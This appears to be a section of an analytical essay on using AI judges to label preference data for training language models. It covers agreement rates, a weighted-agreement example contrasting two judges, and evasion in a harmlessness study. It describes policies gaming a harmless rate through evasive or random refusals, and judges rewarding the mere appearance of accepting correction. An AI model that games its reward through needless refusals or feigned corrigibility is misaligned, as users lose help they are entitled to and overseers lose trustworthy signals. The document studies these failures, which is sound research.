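If ρ is zero, training on helpfulness leaves honesty at the SFT model's level, even though the judge's labels don't depend on it. If helpful-sounding answers tend to be slightly less honest, with ρ at −0.2 and β at 0.25, average helpfulness rises by 4 and average honesty falls by 0.8. The share of responses with honesty below −3 rises from 0.13% to 1.4%.

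Raters who gave the two qualities equal weight would agree with this judge on about 72% of pairs. They would also consider its policy a large improvement, because the total rises by 3.2. The outcome is bad only if very dishonest responses do harm that no amount of helpfulness can offset.

Yudkowsky's claim applies to a trained judge only if the judge omits or badly underrates something people care about, training reduces that thing enough to matter, and losing it ruins the result rather than just making it less valuable. In the essay, nothing keeps the imagined minds close to ordinary human behaviour. A policy trained with a KL penalty, however, starts from a model of human writing and stays near it. This protects many values that no judge scored, though the protection weakens as optimization pressure grows.

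### Equal agreement with unequal stakes

An agreement rate counts every pair equally, so it can be the same for a judge that errs on trivial pairs and one that errs on rare, grave ones. Suppose two judges, C and D, label the same 1,000 pairs and the human raters are always right. The severity of a mistake is the difference in value between the two responses.

| Kind of pair | Number of pairs | Cost of each mistake | Mistakes by judge C | Mistakes by judge D |
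|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responses nearly equal | 280 | 0.1 | 280 | 270 |
| One response clearly better | 710 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| One response dangerous | 10 | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Total cost | | | 28 | 1,027 |

Both judges have an agreement rate of 72%, but judge D's mistakes cost 37 times as much. A weighted agreement rate separates them:

$$\text{weighted agreement} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\mathbb{1}[a_i = h_i]}{\sum_i w_i},$$

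where w_i is the cost of a mistake on pair i. Judge C now scores 98% and judge D 41%.

Training could widen the gap further if a reward model learns from judge D to score dangerous responses too high, as in the earlier example of compliments.

Weighting requires somebody to decide how bad each mistake would be, which is a value judgment and often a harder one than choosing the better response. The ten dangerous pairs also dominate the weighted result, so a reliable estimate needs many more of them than a random sample provides. A separate test of only serious cases would be simpler, and it would distinguish the two judges because judge C would get every case right and judge D would get them all wrong.

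### Two readings of the harmlessness result

In Lee and colleagues' harmlessness task, the AI judge matched the human raters on only 72.1% of pairs, yet human evaluators rated the policy trained on the judge's labels harmless more often than the policy trained on human labels.

On the favourable reading, agreement understated how good the judge's criterion was. Evaluators rated many of the trained policies' responses as equally safe, and the same may be true of the training pairs. If raters had to guess on 56% of the pairs because both responses were equally safe, even a perfect judge would agree with them only 72% of the time. Most of the disagreements would then be like judge C's.

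The reward model trained on human labels supports this reading. After training on tens of thousands of those labels, it predicted new harmlessness labels only 72.1% of the time, the same rate as the AI judge, which had seen two worked examples. For helpful replies, the reward model did seven points better than the judge. The harmlessness labels may therefore be harder for anyone to predict. This evidence is only suggestive, because the reward model was small and the two figures come from different pairs.

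The less favourable reading is that the task rewarded evasion. The judge's instructions were only to pick the more harmful response, with no mention of helpfulness. In one of the two examples, a user asks how to embezzle money, and the less harmful response claims not to understand and asks for an explanation. In the other, a user asks how to put ransomware on someone's computer, and the less harmful response describes ransomware without giving instructions. The prompt therefore didn't favour only non-answers, but a policy could still do well by giving them.

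The harmless rate reveals little about whether human values have been specified, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose that the trained policy differs from the SFT model only in declining some requests, that every refusal counts as harmless, and that the SFT model never declined. To raise the harmless rate from 64% to 88%, the policy could decline 24% of all requests, choosing only ones it would otherwise have answered harmfully. It could also decline requests at random, but it would then have to refuse two thirds of them. Both policies would have the same harmless rate, though most people would probably endorse the first and find the second nearly useless.

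Training on human labels could also have rewarded evasive answers, since the human raters, too, had judged safety alone. AI labels might have pushed the policy further toward evasion if they were more consistent than human labels. *Constitutional AI* provides some evidence against this, because its policy trained on AI labels was almost never evasive, but its judge followed different instructions.

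To decide between the readings, evaluators would have to rate the same responses for helpfulness, and developers would have to test the policy on requests that only sound dangerous, such as how to dispose of old medicines. If the policy still answered these well, that would support the favourable reading. Evaluators would also need to grade severity. Under a yes-or-no rating, a rude remark and working instructions for a weapon each count as one harmful response, so a policy that gives half as many harmful responses could still do more harm.

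### Changing the setup

Some replies to the problem accept that an agreement rate can't establish adequacy and change the procedure instead.

Developers can give the judge written principles so that it doesn't have to infer the raters' criteria. If a principle favors open answers over evasive ones, the judge should disagree with raters who rewarded evasion, and a lower agreement rate may be a sign of success. A fair test needs raters who apply the same principle. Written principles can also be incomplete. Lee and colleagues asked their judge for "the most helpful and honest response" in one task and only about harm in another, so neither set of labels shows how to trade off honesty against safety.

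Another option is to use a better judge. Lee and colleagues found that agreement on summaries rose with the size of the judge, and they point out that an even larger one may be affordable because it labels each pair only once. But two people disagree on about a quarter of such pairs, so the agreement rate becomes less informative as judges start to notice things that raters miss. Collecting more labels from the same judge would not correct its systematic errors.

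Human review of disputed cases could help most with a judge like D, if the dangerous pairs reach a reviewer. Where human labels exist, reviewers can find all ten of judge D's grave mistakes by checking its 280 disagreements with the raters. But most AI-labelled pairs have no human label. Reviewing the pairs that the judge labels with the least confidence will miss its high-confidence mistakes, and a random audit will include few dangerous pairs if they are rare. Developers could instead have experts review every pair on certain topics, such as medication, as well as pairs on which two unrelated judges disagree. Reviewing the trained policy's responses in the same way would provide evidence for the third premise.

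A more radical change is to choose a less ambitious criterion. In his comments on Barnett's post, Yudkowsky rejects putting a language model's picture of human moral talk in charge of a superintelligence. He would rather aim for "corrigibility" (roughly, letting people correct the system), low impact on the world, and "soft optimization", which stops short of pushing any goal to its extreme. A KL penalty and early stopping are modest versions of soft optimization. Yudkowsky believes that such aims are missing from the training data because people don't have them as values. Another commenter answers that people write about them, so a language model can learn the concepts. Even if that is right, a developer who used a judge to train for corrigibility would still have to find out whether its labels rewarded accepting correction or only sounding willing to accept it.
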